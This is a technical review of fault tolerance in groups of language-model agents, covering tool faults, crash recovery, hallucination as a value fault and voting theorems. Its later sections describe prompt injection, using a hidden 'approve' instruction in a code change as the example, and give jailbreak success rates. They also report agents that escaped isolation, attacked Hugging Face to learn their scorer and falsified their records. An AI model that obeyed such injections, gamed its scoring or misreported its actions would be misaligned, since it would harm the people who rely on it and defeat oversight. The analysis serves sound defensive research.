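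Regular "still alive" messages do not show that an agent is making progress, because the harness can keep sending them while the model repeats the same useless step. Detecting a loop requires some measure of progress, and even a simple one, such as a limit on tool calls, will stop some agents that are working normally.

### Loud and quiet tool faults

An agent's tools can also fail, and whether the agent then fails depends partly on whether it notices. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this with six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. The models were a reasoning version and an ordinary version from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. None is a current frontier model. Kraishan injected at most one fault per trial, after which the tools worked normally again, except that a removed tool could stay unavailable.

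In 226 of the 1,920 trials the agent never triggered the fault, which left 1,694 to analyse. Another model then classified each agent's text by whether the agent had treated the tool's result as a problem. Its classifications matched a human coder's in 86 per cent of the trials they both coded.

| Injected fault | Class of the tool's failure | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a separate fault-free run |
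|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Time-out error | Omission | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool removed | Crash with notice | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed, call rejected | Omission with notice | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | Value failure | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Kraishan calls the faults that produce an error message "loud" and the wrong-value fault "quiet". The time-out was loud only because the harness had turned the tool's lack of response into an error message the model could read. Without a time-out in the harness, the agent would have kept waiting.

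Only removing the tool clearly changed the final state of the environment. The wrong values did little damage by this measure, but it doesn't cover what the agents tell anyone. An agent that reads a false account balance and repeats it to its peers commits a value failure even though the environment is intact.

The reasoning models recovered from faults about as often as their non-reasoning counterparts. They treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action more often. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check every result, which made no measurable difference.

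The trials also show why loops are hard to detect. After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2 per cent of trials, depending on the fault, but used identical arguments in less than 2 per cent. A detector that flags identical calls would miss nearly all of this repetition, and one that flags repeated use of a tool would also stop agents that were retrying sensibly. Kraishan's limit of 15 calls ended 23.2 per cent of the trials in which nothing had gone wrong.

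### Restarting an agent that has already acted

When a database replica crashes, the usual remedy is to restore a saved state and replay the requests that came after it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that this assumes execution is deterministic and idempotent (doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once). Language-model agents have neither property, because running a task again samples new output, and the new tool calls may repeat the effects of the old ones. In Kraishan's fault-free trials, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time.

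Suppose an agent orders a laptop and crashes before the supplier's confirmation arrives. The company may receive two laptops if the restarted agent orders again, or none if it assumes that the first order went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends treating the outcome as uncertain until the service provides evidence, which here means checking the supplier's records.

*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, gives a rule for recovering from a crash. The software records its intention to send an order before sending it. If it finds no record after a crash, it never sent the order. If it finds a record and proof that sending had not begun, it can safely drop the order. Otherwise, it treats the outcome as unknown until a receipt or similar evidence settles it. A time-out or a dead process never counts as evidence that the action did not happen.

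*Tracking State Footprints* proposes two further precautions. The harness can label each tool call with an idempotency key, which lets the service recognise and ignore repeated requests. The harness should generate this key, since a restarted model might write a different one. The harness can also log every model output and tool response, so that a restarted agent reuses the logged results up to the point of failure instead of generating new ones. These precautions are not yet standard. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call took effect exactly once.

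Restoring a saved state can be risky even if the save is intact. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists several risks, including saves that omit part of the agent's state and saves that no longer match the outside world. For example, if an agent sends an email after lunch and is then restored to its state from before lunch, it has no record of the email, though the recipient still has it.

Lost context can also break an agreement. Suppose three agents use a quorum of two, and A and B vote to merge a code change. B then crashes, and its harness restarts it with no record of its vote. If B is asked again, it may answer "reject" and form a quorum with C for the opposite decision. B has then cast two conflicting votes, although it is not malicious and neither A nor C sent a false message. The 2f + 1 figure for crashes assumes that a crashed agent either stays down or comes back with its votes intact.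 The harness can ensure this by saving each vote to disk before sending it and resending the saved vote after a restart.

### Groups that never decide

A group can lose liveness even if every agent answers promptly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, groups of agents tried to settle on a number. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and no agent had a reason to prefer any number. In every round, each honest agent sent all the others a proposal and a short justification, read theirs, and voted to stop or continue. If two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, the game ended, and the consensus was valid if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it, and invalid otherwise. If 50 rounds passed without enough votes to stop, the game ended with no consensus.

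The first 600 runs contained no Byzantine agents, and only 41.6 per cent ended in valid consensus. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen. Ordinary code would have solved this version in one round, for instance by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number, which is a good reason to leave the agreement procedure to the harness and ask the model only for its vote. However, both models are small, and stronger ones may do better.

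When the prompt warned Qwen3-14B agents that the network might contain Byzantine agents, they reached valid consensus in 59.1 per cent of runs, against 75.4 per cent without the warning, and took about twice as long. The prompt without the warning also told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust one another, so this reassurance may account for part of the difference.

The next runs added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, with 25 runs for each number of Byzantine agents. A single Byzantine agent was enough to make consensus collapse. Agreement on an invalid value remained rare throughout, so nearly all the additional failures were losses of liveness.

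The rules of the game contributed to this result. With three or four Byzantine agents, the two-thirds rule requires eight votes to stop, so a single hesitant honest agent can keep the game going. The prompt also told honest agents that winning required all agents to propose the same value, which a disruptive agent can easily prevent. Wrong values were hard to produce because Byzantine agents could not send different messages to different recipients, and any honest agent's starting number counted as valid. Even talking the group into the most extreme of those numbers would not have counted as a failure. The experiment therefore shows how easily such groups stall, but gives less evidence of how easily an attacker could mislead them when the choice matters.

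### When an omission becomes a wrong answer

A failure can change class as it moves through a system. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In each incident, the system was failing while its automated checks reported no problem.

One nightly job used a language model to summarise some 290 notes in batches, then find common themes in the summaries. A malformed character cut one request short, and the software in front of the model rejected it. The summarising step should then have returned nothing, but its logging function wrote error messages to the same output as the summaries, so the next step received the errors as though they were notes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. An omission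 in one step had caused a value failure in the next. Sending the error messages to a separate output was enough to keep them from reaching the next step.

In another incident, a model call failed and a simple fallback program sent leftover headings in place of a weekly review, but recorded the model as the author. This change of class does not require a language model. Wu describes two more fabrications, but they began with misplaced or unlabelled text rather than a missing answer.

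The change can also go the other way. An agent wrote "task complete" notes into a file that also controlled the system's heartbeat mode. From then on, the model answered every message with a bare acknowledgement, which the gateway was designed to remove, so the user received nothing for 13 hours. A time-out on messages reaching the user would have caught the failure, but one on the model would not, because the model replied every time.

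Wu's study covers one system, which Wu also operates, and an AI model helped write both the incident reports and the paper. The study included only silent failures, so its counts are weak evidence of how common such failures are. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers a broader sample and confirms 170 silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks. But those runs came from security-focused datasets, so they do not show how often a missing answer turns into an invented one.

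Pandey and Singh found a similar change of class in their own test system. Simultaneous requests could overwrite one another's conversation history, replacing some turns with fragments of other conversations. The model answered from whatever history it received, and every response had a success status code. The fault hardly showed with five simultaneous conversations, but with 100, only about 28 per cent kept their context.

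The change of class raises the number of agents a protocol needs to tolerate one failure from two to three, because the group now needs a majority vote. The vote still fails if two agents invent the same thing from the same broken source. A harness can reduce the need for extra agents by marking missing input as missing and by sending an abstention when the agent cannot do its task without that input.

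## Hallucination as a wrong value from a rule-following agent

An agent can also give a false answer even when its input is complete and accurate, and its harness signs the reply and sends it to every peer before the deadline. In the classical scheme, this is an incorrect computation fault. The class fits well but not perfectly, because it describes processors that should compute the same function every time, which language models don't do.

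### Ruling out the other classes

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in all ten independent trials. Suppose that agent A runs this model and must report the count to agents B, C and D. A receives the word intact, so whoever supplied it is not at fault. A replies in time, which rules out crash, omission and timing failures. Its harness sends the same signed "2" to all three peers, so A has not equivocated. A's fault is that it computed a wrong result from correct inputs. Canini's university lecture *Byzantine Fault Tolerance* lists incorrect computation, conflicting messages and collusion as separate things that a Byzantine component might do, and A has done only the first.

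The classification is less obvious when the answer is not in the input. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Even if the model lacked the inputs to compute the date, it could have given a correct output, because the prompt allowed it not to answer and declining required no further information.

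If the prompt had required a date, the model could have been right only by luck, and the fault would be at least partly in the request. A harness can avoid this ambiguity by always accepting "don't know" as a reply.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the distribution of text in a large corpus. They prove that this would produce some false statements even if the corpus contained none, by relating two tasks. One is to generate a valid answer. The other is to judge whether a given answer is valid, where half the test cases are valid examples and half are errors picked at random. Any model that generates answers can also judge them, by accepting those to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers. Let G be the share of generated answers that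 are wrong and J the share of test cases that the model misjudges. Then

G ≥ 2J − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining.

If a birthday cannot be inferred from the training data and, for simplicity, "don't know" is not an available answer, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date when used as a classifier. It misclassifies all the valid test cases, which are half the total, and none of the invalid ones, so J is 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is consistent with the bound.

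For arbitrary facts of this kind, the bound implies that a pretrained model should hallucinate at least as often as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Developers then use post-training partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to how benchmarks are scored, though they argue this from incentives and don't prove it. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "don't know". Even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right therefore scores better on average than answering "don't know", and developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up with models that guess.

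In terms of fault classes, such scoring replaces omissions with value failures. This is worse for anyone building a group of agents, because the group needs more agents to tolerate wrong answers than missing ones.

Error rates vary too much between tasks for a single figure to be useful. DeepSeek-V3 was wrong in all ten letter counts and all three birthday attempts, but Kalai and colleagues ran those trials in May 2025 and chose the questions as illustrations. With current models, about a quarter of the Incident-Arena runs ended with a false or premature report that the repair was finished.

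### One answer for everyone, or a new one for each

An honest agent can equivocate, and so become Byzantine in the narrow sense, if its harness queries the model separately for each recipient. The three birthdays can show this with four agents. Suppose A must tell B, C and D the date. The peers either use the value A sent them directly or first forward it to one another, as in the two-round procedure of Pease and colleagues.

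| A's harness | A sends to B, C and D | Peers use A's message directly | Peers forward it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples once and sends copies | 3 July, 3 July, 3 July | All hold 3 July | All hold 3 July |
| Samples for each recipient | 3 July, 15 June, 1 January | Each holds a different date | No two reports match, so all use the default |

Sampling once keeps the peers consistent without any forwarding, but leaves them all with the same wrong value. With repeated sampling and forwarding, they agree on a default value such as "unknown", which is better. The disagreement between the samples shows that the model was guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that detect hallucinations from inconsistent answers to related questions. A harness can get the same benefit without forwarding by sampling several times in private, then sending every peer either the same answer or the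 same abstention.

Resampling does more damage when every agent does it, which is likely if they all run the same harness. Suppose that four agents vote on a code change in a single round. Each counts four votes, including its own, and acts on any three that match. The case is borderline, so each model says "merge" half the time and "reject" half the time. If every harness samples a new vote for each count, a given agent has a 5/16 chance of counting a quorum for "merge" and the same chance of counting one for "reject". The chance that at least one of the four agents decides to merge while another decides to reject is

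1 − 2(11/16)⁴ + (6/16)⁴ ≈ 57 per cent.

If each model says "merge" 90 per cent of the time, the chance that agents reach opposite decisions is still about 1.5 per cent. A protocol that tolerates one Byzantine fault gives no protection, because all four agents have equivocated. If each harness samples its model once and sends the same vote to every agent, all agents count the same four votes and can never reach opposite decisions. When each model is equally likely to vote either way, the votes split two against two 37.5 per cent of the time and the agents decide nothing, which affects only liveness.

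Accidental equivocation is much older than language models. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, point out that processors can get different values from a working input device if they read it while it is changing. For example, two processors that read a clock as it ticks may record different times. Their remedy is to synchronise the reads. They add that if the processors take the median of their reports, the result lies within the range that the device supplied. Taking the median would also work for an agent's cost estimates, but not for answers in prose, which have no median.

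In another example, from Harvard's *PBFT* course notes on a Byzantine consensus protocol, a cosmic ray flips a bit in one copy of a message, so the sender appears to have equivocated. Byzantine consensus would handle this, but a checksum detects it with far less overhead, and the notes recommend such specific remedies wherever they exist. The corresponding remedy for agents is to sample once and send every recipient the same output. Neither remedy is enough against a sender that intends to equivocate, because the attacker controls the software that would apply it.

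He and Yu build the remedy into their model by assuming that a protocol-compliant agent signs at most one judgement per "admission instance", identified by the round, the proposed change, the system's state and the evidence. Their proof of agreement requires a stronger rule, that the agent endorses at most one change for each position in the log. The first rule doesn't guarantee this, because two rival changes for position 7 are separate instances and an agent could endorse both. A language model that judges each change on its merits may well do so. The harness therefore has to record which change the agent has endorsed for each position. It must also follow the protocol's rules for moving to a new round, because asking the model again could produce a different verdict.

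### A rate per question, not a fixed set of faulty agents

Classical proofs assume that each component is either faulty or non-faulty, and that at most f are faulty. Hallucination does not fit this division, because every agent answers some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

Suppose that four agents each err on 5 per cent of questions, independently of one another. The chance that two or more are wrong on any one question is about 1.4 per cent, but the chance that every agent errs at least once over 100 questions is about 98 per cent. A designer who counts an agent as faulty for the whole run if it ever errs would therefore almost certainly count all four as faulty, which no protocol can tolerate. Counting faults separately for each question is more sensible, but the chance of staying within the limit of one faulty agent on all 100 questions is still only 24 per cent.

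Removing the faulty component, which is the usual response, doesn't help either. If a group removed every agent that gave a wrong answer, half its members would be gone after about 14 questions, and the remaining agents would be no more accurate than those removed.

In each round of Lee and colleagues' protocol, an agent scores its neighbours' answers, ignores the F lowest-scoring neighbours and revises its own answer using the rest. Because the agent makes a new selection each round, a neighbour that was wrong in one round can contribute in the next. But F is fixed, so the filter discards good answers when fewer than F neighbours are wrong and lets bad ones through when more than F are. It also relies on the agent's ability to recognise a bad answer.

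He and Yu replace the fixed number with a budget. They choose a probability, and the budget is the smallest number of false endorsements that protocol-compliant agents have at most that probability of exceeding. For example, four agents might each wrongly approve a bad change 5 per cent of the time, again independently. If the chosen probability is also 5 per cent, the budget for a single change is one, because two or more of the agents err only 1.4 per cent of the time.

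For a whole set of changes, their definition requires the budget to hold even for the change that attracts the most false endorsements. With 100 bad changes, this raises the budget to two. However, their estimation procedure counts the errors on each test case and takes a high quantile of the counts, which would give a budget of one if there were enough test cases. The result is therefore suitable as a budget for a typical decision, but not for a year of decisions.

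The 5 per cent is also an average over questions, so it does not show whether errors are concentrated on particular questions. If all four agents always fail on the same 5 per cent of questions and never on the others, each still has a 5 per cent error rate, but the chance of two or more errors on a question rises from 1.4 to 5 per cent. He and Yu warn that an adversary who can choose the questions may steer a group towards such cases.

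### Truth lies outside the protocol

An agent can check a peer's signature, message format and arrival time because the protocol defines all three, but it has no comparable way to check whether the message is true. For analysis only, He and Yu define a function that is 1 if a proposed change is valid in the current state and 0 otherwise. A running system can at best approximate this function.

How easily an agent's answer can be checked depends partly on the task. A harness can run a function's tests to see whether it passes. If two agents add up the same column of figures and disagree, a third addition will usually settle the dispute. But for the diagnoses that *Beyond Federated Learning* discusses, the outcome that confirms or refutes an agent's reasoning may emerge weeks or months later, and by then other agents may have adopted the reasoning.

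Consensus researchers have long had a concept for this, called external validity. A protocol with this property accepts a value only if it passes a test that every correct participant can run with the same result, such as checking that a payment does not exceed the balance. Much of the work given to agents has no such test, so it depends on their own judgement. For example, a designer might ask four agents whether a contract contains an unusual clause because no program can answer that question reliably.

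The algorithms in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* can ensure that all working processors use the same input value, but not that the value is correct. A faulty input device may supply meaningless values, so the paper proposes using several devices, such as redundant radars. For agents, that would mean separate sources of evidence, since four agents that read the same wrong document are all relying on one faulty source.

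### Errors that coincide and errors that scatter

Several wrong answers threaten safety if they match and liveness if they differ. Suppose four agents count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", where the right answer is 1, and need a quorum of three.

| Answers | Errors | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | One | 1, which is right |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | Two that coincide | None |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | Three that coincide | 2, which is wrong |
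| 1, 2, 3, 7 | Three that scatter | None |

The third row is a coherent fault in He and Yu's terms, and violates safety if the specification requires true decisions. The fourth is a dispersive fault and violates only liveness. In the second row, the errors coincide but are too few to fill a quorum, so they also violate only liveness.

Models' errors coincide partly because the models resemble one another, and researchers have measured the correlation between their mistakes. Errors also coincide more often when fewer wrong answers are available. When counting letters, DeepSeek-V3 gave only two different wrong answers, 2 and 3. If four agents all err and each is equally likely to say 2 or 3, at least three of them match 62.5 per cent of the time. If they instead guess a birthday at random from 364 wrong dates, the chance that at least three match is about 1 in 33,000. Real guesses are less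 evenly spread, and 1 January seems like a date several models might choose.

A yes-or-no vote is the worst case, because all wrong approvals are identical. He and Yu's main model uses this kind of vote, in which agents endorse a proposed change, reject it or abstain. A designer could instead ask for an answer that can be wrong in more ways. For example, instead of asking whether a command is safe, the harness could ask each agent to list the files the command would delete, then compare the lists. Agents that misread the command in different ways would produce different lists, and the vote would stall instead of approving the deletion.

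Agents can give different answers without any of them being wrong. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, any honest agent's starting number was acceptable, yet most groups of honest agents failed to settle on one. He and Yu describe two models that write the same access rule for a storage bucket but list its fields in a different order. If the protocol compares fingerprints of the raw text, it counts the two rules as different and the vote splits. The harness can prevent this by converting both rules to a standard form before comparing them.

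Standardising can also make approvals of different things look like agreement. Suppose one agent reads a wildcard in the rule as covering every subfolder, while another reads it as covering only the top folder. If the standard form is the same for both, the protocol counts two endorsements of one rule. The software must therefore either capture what a rule does or ensure that all agents interpret it the same way.

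How often pairs of agents err together does not determine how often a whole quorum does. Suppose that three agents each err on half of all questions, and that any two err together on a quarter. If their errors are independent, all three err together on an eighth of the questions. But the same figures also fit a pattern in which either no agent errs or exactly two do, so the three never all err together. They also fit one in which either exactly one agent errs or all three do, and all three then err together on a quarter of the questions. He and Yu therefore want designers to measure the size of the largest group that endorses the same bad change.

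### What a vote can establish

He and Yu prove four theorems about the gap between agreement (deciding alike) and validity (deciding correctly). They call a set of q matching signed endorsements a certificate.

Theorem 5.1 states that agreement does not imply validity. The proof gives an example with four agents, none of them Byzantine, a quorum of three, and an invalid proposed change. Agents A, B and C each sign one endorsement of the change, and D abstains. The three endorsements form a correct certificate, so any consensus protocol that accepts such certificates will adopt the change. All four agents then record the same wrong decision.

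Theorem 5.2 shows that a stricter voting rule, such as requiring all four agents to approve, does not help if it considers only the agents' identities and the judgements they sign, unless the designer also assumes some limit on their errors. Any useful rule must accept at least one possible record of votes. Suppose it accepts four endorsements of a command to delete backups that the evidence describes as obsolete. The backups may really be obsolete, or the description may be mistaken and they may be the only copies. The agents see the same evidence and sign the same endorsements in both cases, so the rule must accept the command in both. If nothing limits the agents' errors, they might endorse the command every time in the second case, and the rule would then approve an invalid change with certainty.

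Theorem 5.3 covers the case where a hidden flaw makes every copy of a model endorse the same bad change, and there are enough copies to form a quorum by themselves. The bad change then obtains a certificate whenever the flaw takes effect, so the probability of a bad certificate is at least the probability that the flaw takes effect. If three of four agents run the same model and the flaw affects 1 per cent of requests, the risk is at least 1 per cent. It remains at least 1 per cent if the designer adds 36 more copies, whereas a calculation that assumed independent errors would show it falling almost to zero.

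The theorem does not imply that copies always err together, and a single model gave the three different birthdays. It also sets no minimum when there are too few copies to fill a quorum. In a group of two copies and two other models, two copies with a shared flaw could block a quorum of three but could not form one by themselves.

According to Theorem 5.4, a protocol that uses only votes cannot guarantee validity without outside grounding. He and Yu list four kinds: a deterministic test of validity, a trusted verifier, independent evidence that the change is valid, and a known limit on how many agents will falsely endorse a change. The proof assumes that a protocol guarantees validity without any of these, then considers the two situations from Theorem 5.2. The protocol has to treat them alike, so it accepts an invalid change in one of them.

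The limit on false endorsements differs from the other three. It does not show whether a particular change is valid, and if it comes from sampling, it can support only a probabilistic guarantee. It also depends on earlier tests with known answers, so correct answers are needed before the vote instead of during it.

Much of this follows from the definitions. If a model allows rule-following agents to be wrong without limiting how many, all of them might be wrong at once. Theorem 5.1 restates for agents what *The Byzantine Generals Problem* states about faulty input devices. Theorem 5.2 uses a standard argument in distributed computing, that a rule cannot distinguish two situations if it receives the same information in both, and Theorem 5.4 is largely a corollary of it. Theorem 5.3 takes one line of probability theory. The concern behind Theorem 5.3 is also old, since He and Yu cite a 1986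 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together.

The theorems are still useful because they show which remedies cannot work. Adding signatures, rounds of voting or more copies of the same model in response to hallucination does nothing to establish whether the answer is true. He and Yu's more original contribution is to separate the budget for false endorsements, which threaten validity, from the budget for missing or unusable votes, which threaten liveness. The size of each budget for real agents remains an empirical question. He and Yu describe how to measure both, but their worked example uses hypothetical committees.

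## Jailbroken and hijacked agents

A jailbreak or hijacking, unlike a hallucination, is usually caused by an input that someone chose on purpose. This matters when agents vote as a group, because an attacker can look for an input that makes several of them fail in the same way.

MAFTIA, a European research project of the early 2000s on systems that keep working despite break-ins, described such failures as a sequence of attack, vulnerability and intrusion. An attack is a malicious external fault, and an intrusion is the internal fault that results when the attack exploits a vulnerability.

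Suppose someone hides an instruction in the description of a code change, telling the agent reviewing it to approve. The intrusion begins when this instruction displaces the agent's real task. The error is the word "approve" in the agent's draft vote, and the failure is the vote it sends. Developers can filter suspicious text out of documents, train the model to ignore such text, or limit the damage an agent can do after following it. A vote among several agents limits the damage only if the intrusion has reached few of them.

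Training has not removed models' tendency to follow instructions in the text they read, partly because the tendency comes from an ability that users want. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document could not follow the set-up steps in a software manual. Avižienis and colleagues note that developers sometimes deliberately accept a vulnerability for the sake of usability. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in the general case but says that defences in specific cases are getting much better.

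### How often attacks succeed

Several developers publish success rates from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. The benchmark hides instructions in material that an agent reads while coding, calling tools or operating a computer. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The middle column comes from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, as reported by Schneier and in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The right-hand column comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

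| Model | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | |

The two columns are not directly comparable, since GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0 per cent in one and 27.0 per cent in the other. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan collected in early 2026, and Anthropic's probably used a different selection of attacks or other settings.

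The success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In Anthropic's test, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38 per cent. The gap is larger for an older model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time and a series of 100 attempts succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if attempts were independent. Successes therefore seem to be concentrated in certain scenarios, where the model is much weaker than its average suggests.

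The agent's task matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with additional safeguards. The Decoder reports no successful injections in 129 scenarios against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the true rate could still be up to about 2.3 per cent. This estimate applies only if real attacks resemble the ones tested.

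OpenAI also attacks its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's failure rate as about 0.05 per cent for attacks directly from the user and 3.77 per cent for those through tools or outside content. OpenAI reports 0.01 and 0.21 per cent for Astra. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in training too, so Astra may have learned to resist that attacker in particular. This could partly explain why Astra's failure rate on Gray Swan's attacks is so much higher, although 15 attempts also give an attacker more chances than one.

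OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests in which attackers sought forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals. OpenAI also runs separate programs that look for misuse, so a jailbreak that gets past the model may still fail.

Not every developer publishes comparable figures. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 and Llama, and found that only Anthropic's showed how attackers' success grew with repeated attempts. Google had published no injection results. A designer choosing a model for a group of agents may therefore have to rerun the attacks with the tools and permissions the agents will have.

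### One document, every reviewer

When four agents vote on a code change, each has to read it, so an instruction hidden in the change reaches all four. If they run the same model, they all have the same vulnerability. With a quorum of three, the instruction needs to work on only three of them.

Suppose such instructions work on a given model 2 per cent of the time. If the four agents failed independently, three or more would follow the instruction in about one vote in 32,000. Suppose instead that one instruction in twenty works 40 per cent of the time and the others never work. The average is still 2 per cent, but three or more agents now follow the instruction in about one vote in 110. The concentration of successes in Gray Swan's results suggests the second case is more realistic. An attacker with access to the same model can improve the odds further by testing instructions in private and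 using one that works nearly every time.

Adding more copies of the agent does not solve the problem, because they all read the same document. Ten agents can tolerate three faulty ones under the bound n ≥ 3f + 1, but all ten may obey the document.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which the same input activates every time, from elusive ones, which depend on conditions that are hard to reproduce. They consider identical copies adequate against elusive design faults, because the system can go back and retry, but solid faults require separately designed versions. An attacker's instruction that works on one attempt in thirty activates an elusive fault, since the result depends on which words the model samples. Retrying helps less here than against a chance event, because the attacker can retry too. An instruction that works nearly every time activates what is effectively a solid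 fault, so a second copy of the model offers no protection.

A different model might resist an instruction that defeats the first, but the benchmark rates show only how often each model gives in on average, not whether the same instruction defeats several models. Giving the agents separate evidence also has limits. One agent can check the test results while another reads the code, but each must read some account of the change to vote sensibly, and the attacker may have written that account.

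Even when voting works, it can hide a compromised agent. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking faults may conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. If an attacker controls one of four agents, the other three still form a quorum and the decisions look normal. Once a second agent is compromised, the remaining two can't form a quorum by themselves. A hijacked agent can also pass instructions on in its own messages, so the number of faulty agents may grow while the system runs. The harness should therefore record dissenting votes, and somebody should investigate any agent that dissents unusually often, even if the group keeps reaching the right decision.

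### Deviation without an attacker

Many agents can also depart from their task together when nobody has attacked them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to message each other. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

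No malicious person started this. Mistakes in the benchmark gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The agents could communicate through a software service they all used, because it did not keep their activity separate. The benchmark mistakes and the lack of separation were both non-malicious faults in the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues. The agents still did much of what the literature attributes to a Byzantine adversary. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had made its record misrepresent what it did.

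The incident shows why setting f to zero would be a mistake even for a company's own agents in a closed test, since agents can be Byzantine without being attacked. It also shows that agents can coordinate their failures by communicating, in addition to sharing the same flaws. The agents weren't running a consensus protocol, so the incident doesn't show that one fails in such conditions. The counts are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data omitted a small part of the activity.

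Later models may do this less. When OpenAI examined how its models reasoned about similar tasks, 43 per cent of a sample of Sol's runs contained some speculation about other agents and whether to contact them, compared with under 4 per cent for Astra. OpenAI also tested the models on simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where every task could be finished safely. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8 per cent of cases and Astra in 3.4 per cent. Telling the models when to ask for the user's approval lowered the rates to 8.0 per cent for Sol and 3.0 per cent for Astra. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates overstate how often ordinary users would see them. Even so, the results make it hard to justify a fault limit that allows only for attacks.

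### Corrupted agents or corrupted links

The usual bounds count faulty agents, but in *Time Is Not a Healer*, Santoro and Widmayer (1989) counted faulty messages. Every process in their model works correctly, but the network may lose or alter some messages in each round. They proved that losing n − 1 messages per round can be enough to prevent consensus, even in a synchronous system, because the network can then silence one sender completely and choose a different sender each round. If the network can also alter and invent messages, about half as many faults are enough.

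Biely, Charron-Bost and colleagues (2007) got around this result in *Tolerating Corrupted Communication* by limiting altered and lost messages separately and requiring good delivery only in some rounds. Let α be the largest number of altered messages that any process may receive in one round. One of their algorithms reaches consensus if α < n/4. Another allows α < n/2 but needs more reliable delivery to finish.

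These models describe some injections better than a count of faulty agents does. Suppose five agents vote in rounds, and a hostile web page affects agent A in the first round, B in the second, and so on. Each harness keeps the protocol's records itself and gives the model a fresh context every round, so each agent recovers by the next round. After five rounds, every agent has been faulty at some point, so a limit on the number of faulty agents would have to be f = 5, which no protocol can tolerate. But in any one round, each agent receives only one bad message. If we treat that message as one the network altered, then α = 1, which is below 5/4, so the less demanding algorithm suffices.

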